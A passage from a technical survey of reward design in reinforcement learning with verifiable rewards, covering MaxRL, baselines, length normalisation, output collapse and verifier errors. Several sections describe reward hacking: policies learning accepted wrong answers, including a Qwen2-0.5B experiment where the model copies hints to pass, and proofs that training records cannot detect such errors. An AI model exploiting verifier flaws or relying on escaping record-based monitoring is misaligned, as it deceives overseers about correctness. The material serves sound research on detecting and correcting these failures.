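No finite sample can estimate the whole series, so MaxRL keeps the first $T$ terms. The estimator is very simple. Ordinary REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, adds up the gradients of the successful responses and divides by the number of samples $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of successes $K$ instead, and makes no update when there are none. Given at least one success, the average over successes has an expected value of $\nabla_\theta\, p / p$, and the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^N$. The expected update is therefore

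$$
\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p ,
$$

which is exactly the gradient of the series cut off at $T = N$. More samples make REINFORCE less noisy but leave its objective alone. For MaxRL they also change the objective, from $p$ at $N = 1$ towards $\log p$ as $N$ grows. This uncentred estimator is the same as Davis and Recht's rejection sampling, and their exact function for $M$ samples is the same truncated series plus a constant.

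The practical version also subtracts a baseline, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, all divided by the group mean. With two of eight answers correct, the advantages are +3 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. This version corresponds to $T = N - 1$ because it skips groups with no correct answers.

Because MaxRL divides by the mean reward, multiplying both reward values by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages, but adding a constant to both does. The reward for a rejected response must therefore be exactly zero. If a quarter of the responses in a group are correct, rewards of 10 and 0 still give advantages of +3 and −1. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same group a mean of −0.5, and the published algorithm would skip the prompt because it updates only when the mean is positive.

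The case for the logarithm is weaker than the analogy with classifiers suggests. Davis and Recht note that $\log p$ cannot naturally be read as a maximum-likelihood estimate unless the question has a single correct response, and most prompts allow many. The remaining practical argument, which only training experiments can test, is that when training is limited, more of it should go to prompts the model rarely solves.

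### Responses from an older policy

The shift invariance relies on averaging over samples from the current policy. In practice the samples are often slightly out of date, because training makes several updates on one batch or generates responses on separate machines while it continues. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over another policy's samples is generally not zero, so the term produced by adding a constant to both rewards no longer vanishes.

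Suppose the two-response policy now succeeds half the time, but the stored responses come from an older version that succeeded 20% of the time. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the accepted response and −0.5 for the rejected one. All three reward pairs below have a gap of 1, and there is no baseline.

| Rewards | Average update, fresh samples | Average update, old samples |
|---|---|---|
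| 1 and 0 | +0.25 | +0.1 |
| 0 and −1 | +0.25 | +0.4 |
| 2 and 1 | +0.25 | −0.2 |

With rewards of 2 and 1, training on the old samples makes the policy succeed less often. Because both rewards are positive, the update partly imitates the older policy, which failed more often. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) derives the general result that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a term that imitates responses from an earlier version of the policy.

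Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the advantage $r - V$, where the developer chooses the baseline $V$. Lowering $V$ puts more emphasis on high-reward responses, and raising it penalizes low-reward responses more. They prove that the policy improves when $V$ is no greater than the expected reward, and conclude that training on old samples benefits from emphasizing successes more than failures. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the weights for 0/1 rewards and a baseline of $p + \delta$, which are $1 - p - \delta$ for an accepted response and $-(p + \delta)$ for a rejected one. Their difference is 1 for every $\delta$, so $\delta$ does not affect the expected gradient with fresh samples, but it does with old ones.

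Subtracting a group mean still removes any constant that a developer adds to both rewards, even if the samples come from an old policy, but the developer can no longer choose any baseline without consequences. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that the update needs one of two structures for the best policy to remain a stationary point, meaning that training does not push the policy away once it gets there. The first structure multiplies each response's update by the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. That ratio is a product over tokens, so if every token is 1% more likely under the current policy, the ratio reaches about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens.

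The second structure uses a KL penalty and one particular baseline. At the penalized optimum, the reward minus $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the same for every response. In the earlier example with $p_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.5$ and rewards of 0 and 1, it is 0.41 for both accepted and rejected responses. If the baseline is also 0.41, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change, whichever policy generated the samples. The group mean of the penalized rewards gives this baseline automatically. Cao and colleagues also show that a constant shift away from this baseline makes training more pessimistic, meaning that the policy stays closer to behaviour that the stored samples cover well.

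Lowering the baseline has brought modest measured benefits so far. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares the lower-baseline method of Arnal and colleagues with GRPO on old samples. In one setting, their method averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks to GRPO's 46.4%, but GRPO did better on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems. *ASymPO* (2026) identifies another problem when generation and training run in parallel. The positive and negative advantages in a group add up to zero, but the loss multiplies them by log-probabilities under a policy that has since changed. The positive and negative terms in the loss can then differ in size, which makes training unstable.

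### A third reward value

A shift and a rescaling can turn any pair of reward values into 1 and 0. If there is a third value, the same steps fix only two of the three, and the position of the third is still a choice. *Tulu 3* gives 10 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −10 for an unfinished response. Lowering the first two rewards by 10 would preserve the gap between right and wrong answers, but it would also remove any reason to prefer a finished wrong answer to an unfinished one. A reward for admitting ignorance is another third value, and its position determines how confident a policy should be before it answers.

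A third value also changes how GRPO updates the model when every response in a group fails. Suppose that, under the *Tulu 3* rewards, seven of eight responses finish with wrong answers and the eighth runs out of tokens. The mean reward is −1.25 and the standard deviation is about 3.3. The unfinished response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong answer gets +0.38, so GRPO makes the wrong answers more likely. With only two values, all eight responses would get the same reward and the group would have no effect.

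*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards with more than two levels by treating each threshold as a separate success event. For rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the objective is half the log-probability of scoring at least 0.5 plus half the log-probability of scoring 1. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, an improvement in the first has a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and an improvement in the second has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Expected reward would weight both at 0.5. The spacing between reward levels thus weights the thresholds against each other, much as the gap between the two reward values weights tasks against each other. With only two levels, the method reduces to MaxRL.

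### Dividing by response length

The original form of GRPO divides each response's update by the response's length in tokens, $|y|$. Because this length varies between responses, the usual argument for ignoring constants fails here too. Without a baseline, the expected update is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)/|y|]$, the average reward per token. Adding a constant $c$ to both rewards adds $c$ times the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$. A positive constant therefore trains the policy to write shorter responses, and a negative one trains it to write longer responses, whether or not they are correct.

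Subtracting the group mean removes the constant but leaves the uneven weights. A long wrong answer receives the same total penalty as a short one, but the penalty is spread over more tokens, so each token is discouraged less. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours shorter responses among correct ones and longer responses among incorrect ones. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), learning only from accepted responses should therefore shorten a model's outputs, and learning only from rejected ones should lengthen them.

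R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign of developing reasoning skills. Liu and colleagues argue that the length term may account for some of the growth, and report that Dr. GRPO, which removes the term, stops wrong answers from growing longer. They found the same division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, although it is not part of PPO's objective. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists seven other methods that leave it out.

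## What theory says the reward cannot distinguish

The odds formula in the previous section gives the total probability of the accepted responses, but not how that probability is divided among them. A policy that repeats one memorised solution earns the same reward as a policy that can solve the problem in many ways, as long as both always pass the verifier. A policy that writes only incorrect responses also earns that reward if the verifier accepts them all.

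### Equally correct responses

Suppose first that the verifier makes no mistakes. With rewards of 1 and 0, the highest possible expected reward is 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that every distribution over the accepted responses reaches this maximum. Say the apples problem has two accepted solutions, one that adds the purchase first and one that subtracts the gift first. A policy has an expected reward of 1 whether it always writes the first solution, always writes the second, or mixes them in any proportion.

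A reward has only one best policy if a single response scores highest, but a binary reward has infinitely many whenever the verifier accepts more than one response, whatever the reward's two values are. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of binary rewards.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about the gradient. Any policy with all its probability on correct responses is a stationary point, so which of these policies a run ends at depends on the path of training, not on the objective. A binary reward also cannot rank two imperfect responses of different quality, as *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) notes, so a nearly correct response scores the same as gibberish.

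### The filtered model

A KL penalty can break the tie. Among all the policies that always pass, one is closest to the starting model. Dymetman calls it the *filtered model*, and it is the starting model conditioned on acceptance:

$$
\pi_{\mathrm{filt}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/p_{\mathrm{ref}} & \text{if the verifier accepts } y\\ 0 & \text{if the verifier rejects } y.\end{cases}
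$$

A developer could sample from the filtered model by drawing responses from the starting model and discarding those the verifier rejects. Suppose the starting model writes the first solution to the apples problem 15% of the time, the second 5% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The filtered model then writes the first solution 75% of the time and the second 25%, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 1.

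For any policy $\pi$ that always passes, the divergence from the starting model splits into two parts:

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{filt}}) + \log\frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}.
$$

The second part is the same for all of them, and the first is zero only for the filtered model. In the example, the filtered model's divergence is $\log 5$, or 1.61, compared with 1.90 for a policy that always writes the first solution and 3.00 for one that always writes the second.

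With a positive penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy still writes some rejected responses. Dymetman shows that its total variation distance from the filtered model (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) equals its chance of rejection, which approaches zero as $\beta$ does. In the example this chance is 35% at $\beta = 0.5$ and below 0.02% at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0$ the tie returns, so the objective of recipes such as *DAPO*, which dropped the penalty, does not favor variety.

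Even when the penalty is present, it can separate two policies only slightly. The policy that always writes the first solution is 0.29 further from the starting model than the filtered model is. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.001$, this difference changes the penalty by about 0.0003 units of reward.

The $\beta$ that gives a particular acceptance rate depends on the starting model, so Dymetman suggests that developers choose the acceptance rate and calculate $\beta$ from it.

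### Why training may not reach the filtered model

The tie-break applies to the best of all possible distributions. A training run adjusts a particular network's parameters by gradient steps, and both the steps and the network can cause it to reach a different distribution.

The effect of the steps is visible in the simplest policy, which has one adjustable score (a logit) for each response and no KL penalty. The gradient raises the logit of each accepted response in proportion to its current probability, so the more common accepted response gains faster. The figures below come from exact gradient ascent, starting with two accepted responses at 15% and 5% and a single wrong answer at 80%.

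| Accepted in total | Common response | Rare response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 15% | 5% | 3 to 1 |
| 65% | 56% | 9% | 6 to 1 |
| 90% | 83% | 7% | 12 to 1 |
| 99% | 96.5% | 2.5% | 39 to 1 |
| 100% (filtered model) | 75% | 25% | 3 to 1 |

If training went on forever, the common response would take everything. Both responses earn the same reward throughout, and only the head start differs.

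*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives another explanation for the loss. It proves that, if the update includes every correct response, each one gains probability in proportion to its probability under the starting model. Proportional gains alone would keep the ratio at 3 to 1, as in the filtered model. The more damaging effect it describes is a selection bias, because training is more likely to reinforce correct responses to which the starting model already gives high probability. With 16 samples per prompt, a solution the model writes once in a thousand attempts will usually be missing from the batch.

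Dymetman's own explanation is that a language model can learn to repeat one response by making each of its tokens likely after the ones before it. To match the filtered model, it must instead adjust its probabilities wherever accepted responses diverge, so that each response keeps its share. Dymetman cites results showing that, for some fairly simple verifiers, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model.

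If the filtered model is out of reach, the penalized objective has to choose among the policies that the network can represent. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with success probabilities $p$ and $p'$, the advantage of $\pi'$ is

$$
(p' - p) - \beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].
$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, any difference in success probability eventually outweighs any difference in variety. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible responses, three of them accepted. One policy passes 93% of the time and differs from the filtered model by 0.07 in total variation. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response, and differs from the filtered model by 0.54. The second policy has the higher objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064.

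For long responses, a penalty of the size used in *Tulu 3* would stop a model from reciting one text, but would do little to stop it from using one method. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the starting model gives its tokens an average log-probability of −0.3. A policy that always wrote this exact text would have a divergence of 300. With the settings of *Tulu 3*, the penalty would be 15 units of reward, more than the gap of 10 between accepted and rejected responses. If the policy instead always used one method of solution, worded freely, and that method accounted for a tenth of the starting model's accepted responses, the extra divergence would be about 2.3 and the extra penalty about 0.1.

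### A three-token example

Dymetman demonstrates a collapse using a model small enough to compute exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, and every response is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible responses. The verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The starting model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones and passes about 35% of the time.

The trained policy is a bigram model, which generates each token from only the one before it. The third token has to match the first, but the policy has no access to the first when it generates the third, so it cannot represent the filtered model. Dymetman trains the policy by gradient ascent on the penalized reward at several values of $\beta$.

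Entropy measures how varied a policy's responses are. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and about 3.3 for one that gives all 27 possible responses equally often. The starting model has an entropy of about 3.1, and the filtered model about 2.0.

| $1/\beta$ | Entropy | Most likely responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest widely spread |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
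| 10 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 at 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

With a weak enough penalty, the policy passes nearly every time by writing 000. The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six accepted responses whose tokens are not all the same, but the trained policy almost never writes them. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random starting models and found the same pattern. At $1/\beta = 50$ the policies passed 99.6% of the time on average, with a mean entropy of 0.23.

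The bigram model can produce more varied responses than the collapsed policy does. The best version that Dymetman found differs from the filtered model by about 0.37 in total variation, compared with 0.67 for the collapsed policy. But more variety here lowers the pass rate. Another version, chosen to cover the filtered model's responses as well as possible, passes only 39% of the time, so a developer who wants correct answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed policy.

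The restriction to bigrams also explains only part of the collapse. A bigram policy that always passes can use at most three responses, because each middle token has to imply a single first token. Such a policy must therefore lose six accepted responses, but it doesn't have to drop from three to one. The starting model restricted to three such responses passes as often as 000 alone and is closer to the unrestricted starting model, so it has a higher penalized reward at every positive $\beta$. Gradient ascent evidently failed to find it.

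Dymetman reports a related failure even when the policy can represent the filtered model exactly. Training with a weak penalty still collapsed the policy towards a single response, because of the steep early gain from acceptance. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the problem. The path of training thus seems to matter at least as much as what the network can represent.

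Dymetman predicts that weak penalties drive real models towards a few answers, but calls this a qualitative prediction and "not a formal guarantee". The proof covers only the comparison between policies. Applying it to language models relies on the observation that they can easily repeat one answer but struggle to match the filtered model. The prediction is at least consistent with measurements in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that trained models lost access to correct answers on more questions than they gained, even though a softmax never reduces any response's probability exactly to zero.

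One remedy would be to change the divergence. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so a missing solution increases it only slightly. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{filt}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the filtered model's responses and grows large when the policy gives any of them very low probability. Estimating it requires samples from the filtered model or a good approximation of it, and getting them takes a lot of compute when the starting model rarely succeeds.

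### How accepted errors gain ground

The results in the table of common and rare responses don't depend on both responses being correct. Suppose the common one is the accepted error from the first section, 3 + 1 = 4, and the rare one is the valid solution. As acceptance rises from 20% to about 65%, correctness rises from 5% to 9%. Correctness then falls to 2.5% by the time acceptance reaches 99%, although the reward rises throughout.

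Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens in general. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, and they model training as gradient flow, which means gradient ascent in infinitely small steps with no sampling noise. Responses then fall into three groups: correct, accepted error and rejected. Let $p_c$ be the probability of a correct response and $p_e$ the probability of an accepted error. The success probability is $p = p_c + p_e$, and the share of accepted responses that are errors is $h = p_e/p$. With a dot for the rate of change,

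$$
\dot p_c = (1-h)\,\dot p - p\,\dot h .
$$

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. The second is the correctness lost because errors make up more of what it accepts. Reward rises while correctness falls exactly when the second term is larger. Correctness can therefore improve even as the share of errors grows, if acceptance rises quickly enough.

The growth of $h$ depends on how the three groups are related inside the network. Let $s_c$, $s_e$ and $s_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct, accepted-error and rejected groups, so that each points in the direction in parameter space that makes its group more likely. The log-odds of an error among accepted responses, $z = \log(p_e/p_c)$, change at the rate

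$$
\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{h\,\|s_e - s_c\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}} + \underbrace{(s_e - s_c)\cdot(s_c - s_r)}_{\text{leakage}}\Big].
$$

*Hack bias* arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share. It is never negative, and it grows with $h$ when the other quantities are fixed, so errors can make further errors more likely. *Leakage* arises when the direction that separates correct responses from rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, if correct responses tend to be better formatted than rejected ones, and accepted errors are better formatted still, training that improves formatting will favour the errors. Leakage can also be negative, which protects correct responses.

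In the policy with one logit per response, hack bias is $2h$ and leakage is always −1, so accepted errors gain share only if they already make up more than half of the accepted responses. In the example above, $h$ starts at 0.75, so the two sum to +0.5. A neural network has no such fixed threshold because its responses share parameters.

Moya and colleagues tested the formula on small decision problems where they knew whether each response was correct. All runs started with two-thirds of responses accepted. When 10% of the accepted responses were incorrect, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the start. A neural policy behaved the same way.

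They then kept the initial share of errors at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. With a leakage of +1, correctness began to fall after a brief rise. At −1 it fell later, and at −3 it did not fall at all. So runs with the same verifier, initial acceptance and initial share of errors can end very differently. The formula describes only the current moment of training, since all the gradients change as the policy does. To apply it, a developer would first need to know which accepted responses are wrong.

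### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of training, with every prompt, response, verdict, probability, gradient and set of parameters, would not be enough for a developer to find this out.

The proof compares two definitions of correctness that are both consistent with the verifier. Every accepted response is correct under the first, but some are errors under the second. Two training runs, one under each definition, start with the same initial policy and use the same random choices. Both runs sample the same responses, receive the same verdicts and make the same updates, because none of these steps depends on the definition of correctness. Their records are therefore identical after every step. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so its chance of detecting real errors equals its chance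 of a false alarm.

A monitor that knows some accepted responses are errors still cannot tell from the records which ones they are. For any division of the accepted responses into correct ones and errors, swapping the two labels leaves the records unchanged. Whatever the monitor concludes about a particular response, it is therefore wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings.

The same swap shows that no controller using only the record can be guaranteed to make errors rarer without making correct responses rarer. If an adjustment to training achieves this under the original labels, the same adjustment makes correct responses rarer under the swapped labels.

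A KL penalty is subject to this limit because it depends on the distance from the starting model, not on which responses are right. Moya and colleagues derive a bound on how much the probability of accepted errors can change under the penalty, but the bound is very loose. If the starting model passes 20% of the time, the penalty weight $\beta$ would have to be at least 40 for the bound to guarantee a change of no more than ten percentage points. With rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy at that weight would pass only 20.4% of the time.

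*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about setting the rewards themselves. In its tasks, a model either offers a proof that a statement is derivable or declares it underivable and gives evidence. The checker can reject a bad proof, but it cannot distinguish an honest failure on a derivable statement from a bluff on an underivable one. A reward that depends only on the checker must therefore be the same for both, and a developer who wants to penalize bluffing more heavily needs to know which statements are derivable.

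### How much depends on the assumptions

The impossibility results assume no knowledge of the task beyond the verifier's verdicts. The proofs treat every labelling of the accepted responses as possible, including one under which 3 + 1 = 4 is the valid solution to the apples problem and 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 is a mistake. Anyone who can read the problem and do the arithmetic can rule out that labelling. The record contains the text of every response, so a person or a second model with some knowledge of the subject may well find the errors. Moya and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to methods that must work under every labelling.

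These results show that reward curves, gradients and KL distances alone give a developer no information about correctness. Errors may still be easy to find by other means, depending on the task. A reader can spot the mistake in a three-line sum, but may not notice that a long program fails on an input that the tests omit.

Real verifiers also reject some correct responses, as the string matcher did with "four". The monitor still fails when we allow for this, because the labellings used in the proofs are still possible. But the guarantees for the correction described below become weaker, because total correctness now includes correct responses that the verifier rejects. If training removes these responses faster than it adds correct responses that the verifier accepts, total correctness falls even as accepted errors become rarer.

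The analysis also assumes a fixed verifier, but in practice a developer may add tests or replace a judge during training. New tests can reject responses that the old ones accepted, which provides the kind of outside information the proofs exclude. They also change the acceptance rate even if the policy stays the same, so the equations for $p$ and $h$ no longer describe the whole process.

Only the equations of growth and control depend on the assumption of gradient flow. The argument about identical records applies to any training algorithm that does not use correctness labels. To check the equations, Moya and colleagues compared gradient flow with ordinary gradient steps on one of their small problems, and the two stayed close when the steps were small. The comparison used exact gradients and does not cover sampling noise or optimizers such as Adam.

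### Correcting training with audits

The missing information can come from *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the gradient of $p_e$, the direction that makes accepted errors more likely, and push the policy the opposite way with strength $\lambda$.

The simplest version amounts to a third reward value. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the gradient of $p_e$ from the reward gradient is the same as maximizing

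$$
p - \lambda p_e = p_c + (1-\lambda)\,p_e ,
$$

which gives a reward of 1 for a correct response, $1 - \lambda$ for an accepted error and 0 for a rejected response. At $\lambda = 1$ the policy trains on correctness itself. If the developer audits only a fraction of accepted responses, chosen at random, each detected error counts for more. With a quarter audited and $\lambda = 1$, a detected error gets a reward of −3 and an undetected one gets 1, for an average of zero.

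This simple correction can also make correct responses less likely, because they share parameters with the errors. Moya and colleagues therefore propose *projected audit correction*, which removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. Since every accepted response is either correct or an error, the remaining correction increases the rate of correct responses by as much as it reduces the rate of errors. They prove that, at the current policy, errors become rarer and correct responses more common if the correction outweighs the verifier's push towards errors. The theorem assumes that audits cover every error the policy can produce. Partial audits can also work, as long as correcting the errors they reveal changes the parameters in roughly the same direction as correcting the rest.

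The test on a language model uses Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and the model applies it to six digits to produce a 12-digit answer. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Every prompt also includes a hint with the last two digits correct and at least one of the first ten wrong, so a model that copies the hint passes with a wrong answer.

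Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 69.5% of the resulting model's answers, but only 30.5% were correct, so more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong. The researchers then trained the model for 20 rounds with GRPO, alone or with a correction, and with no KL penalty. The figures are averages over five runs.

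| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with projected correction | half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
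| GRPO with simple correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with simple correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

GRPO alone produced a model whose responses were nearly always accepted but almost never correct. With the projected correction, the model was correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. Acceptance was about 99% in all these runs, so a developer who looked only at the reward could not have told the failed run from the successful ones. A second fine-tuning mixture gave the same pattern, with GRPO alone reducing correctness from 31.2% to 0.5%.

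Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing. The projection raised correctness faster but made little difference by the end, when the simple correction was slightly ahead at every level of auditing. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts reached 85.0% after five rounds with the projection and 65.6% without it.

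The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a real language model, but its design made the errors about as easy to learn as possible. The researchers taught the model to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began, and they included the hint in every prompt. The results therefore don't show how often a model would discover a verifier's flaw on its own. Full training runs with faulty verifiers are better evidence of that.

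The audits were also exact and took almost no effort, because a program could compute the right answer to every prompt. An audit of a long proof or a software patch may take an expert hours and still be wrong. Random selection gives every accepted response some chance of an audit, but it cannot help when auditors mistake an error for correct work. Such errors add nothing to the correction, so training continues to reward them.

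## Experiments that change the reward for right and wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of training on two language models. One updated the policy only on correct responses, each with a reward of +1, and the other only on incorrect responses, each with a reward of −1. This is very close to comparing rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect responses with rewards of 0 and −1. Those two schemes should, on average, train a policy in the same direction, but the experiment gave clearly different results for the two versions.

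### Learning only from successes or only from failures

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with 1,024 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. They tested on the MATH test set and on two smaller sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23, and drew 256 responses per problem from the 7B model. They also tried Weighted-REINFORCE, scaling the updates from correct responses by 0.1. The table gives the percentage of problems the 7B model solved with one attempt and with 256. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning.

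| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
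| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Training on correct responses alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 on all three benchmarks. On MATH, it fell behind the base model with as few as four attempts, scoring 81.6% against the base model's 83.7%. Training on incorrect responses alone never reinforced a correct answer, yet it came within two points of the best pass@1 on every benchmark, and its pass@256 was never below the base model's.

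Some of these differences are tiny. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, Weighted-REINFORCE's lead over negative-only training at 256 attempts is a single problem. The MATH test set is much larger, so the fall from 96.9% to 91.2% there is harder to attribute to chance.

The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B. This model has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained only the non-thinking mode, to see whether training would bring out an ability the model already had. In thinking mode, the model solves 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt. Negative-only training brought the non-thinking mode to 94.0%, and GRPO to 93.9%. Positive-only training brought no improvement and considerably lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

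### Why penalties preserve more variety

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by what happens to individual tokens. Suppose the policy has three ways to begin the apples problem. It adds the purchase first 50% of the time and subtracts the gift first 20% of the time, and both lead to the right answer. The other 30% of the time it takes a step that leads to a wrong answer. Treat each beginning as a single token $v$ with probability $\pi_v$ and logit $z_v$. If the policy samples token $y$ and the response earns reward $R$, the update changes the logits in proportion to

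$$
\Delta z_v \;\propto\; \begin{cases} R\,(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y\\ -R\,\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y .\end{cases}
$$

(The formulas in the paper have an extra factor of $\pi_y$. The training loss cancels it at the first update on a batch, because it divides by the token's old probability.)

| Sampled beginning | Reward | Purchase first (50%) | Gift first (20%) | Wrong step (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
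| Purchase first | +1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Gift first | +1 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Wrong step | −1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

Rewarding one valid beginning lowers the probability of both the other valid beginning and the wrong step, while penalizing the wrong step raises the probability of both valid beginnings. On this account, positive-only training concentrates probability on the correct responses the model samples, and negative-only training spreads the freed probability over alternatives that were already fairly likely.

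The account is right about single updates, but it cannot be the whole explanation. If we weight each row by how often it occurs, positive-only and negative-only training change the three logits by exactly the same average amounts, +0.15, +0.06 and −0.21. Both favour the common solution over the rare one, as the theory of collapse in the previous section predicts.

The two methods differ most in how noisy their updates are. Under positive-only training, the gap between the two valid logits widens by 0.7 when the policy samples the common solution and narrows by 1.3 when it samples the rare one. Under negative-only training, the gap widens by 0.3 after each failure and otherwise does not change. The variance of the change is about 30 times larger with positive-only training. With a few samples per prompt, positive-only training can make a valid solution less likely just because the policy did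 not sample it, and the policy then samples it even less often. This drift continues after the policy has mastered a prompt, because every correct response still receives +1. Negative-only training makes no further updates once there are no failures.

Other features of the experiment break the equivalence between the two versions. Zhu and colleagues split each batch into four parts and updated the policy on each in turn, so most updates used samples from a slightly older policy. With such samples, adding a constant to both rewards matters. Their loss also averages over the tokens of a response, which gives long and short responses different weights. The experiment does not separate these causes from sampling noise.

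The formula also shows why penalties do little damage to ordinary language skills. Most tokens in a failed response are unremarkable, and one with a probability of 0.99 has its logit lowered by only 0.01, compared with 0.7 for the wrong step in the example. An entropy bonus, a common way to encourage variety, lacks this protection because it pushes down the tokens the model is most confident in and pushes up implausible ones.

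Negative-only runs kept the entropy of the model's outputs close to the base model's during training, while positive-only runs quickly reduced it. PPO and GRPO fell in between. Zhu and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.001 for PPO and GRPO and none for the one-sided runs, which could explain part of the difference. Negative-only training got noticeably worse after several hundred gradient steps, but Weighted-REINFORCE did not. All their experiments used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics before any reinforcement learning. A method that relies on how the model already ranks alternatives might do worse on a model that ranks them poorly.

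### The case that training narrows what a model can solve

The base model's strong result at 256 attempts is part of a wider dispute about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it does not. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument before answering it. Across a range of open models, pass@k rose much faster with $k$ for the base model than for the trained one, and the base model overtook the trained one at a moderately large $k$. Yue and colleagues inferred that the base model already contains every correct line of reasoning that the trained model uses. In their view, training makes good responses more frequent but loses some others.

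An average can hide which problems a model gained or lost the ability to solve, so Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. They drew the same number of responses from each model, usually between 1,024 and 16,384 per question, and recorded whether at least one passed the verifier. The questions covered mathematics, science, logic, factual recall and programming.

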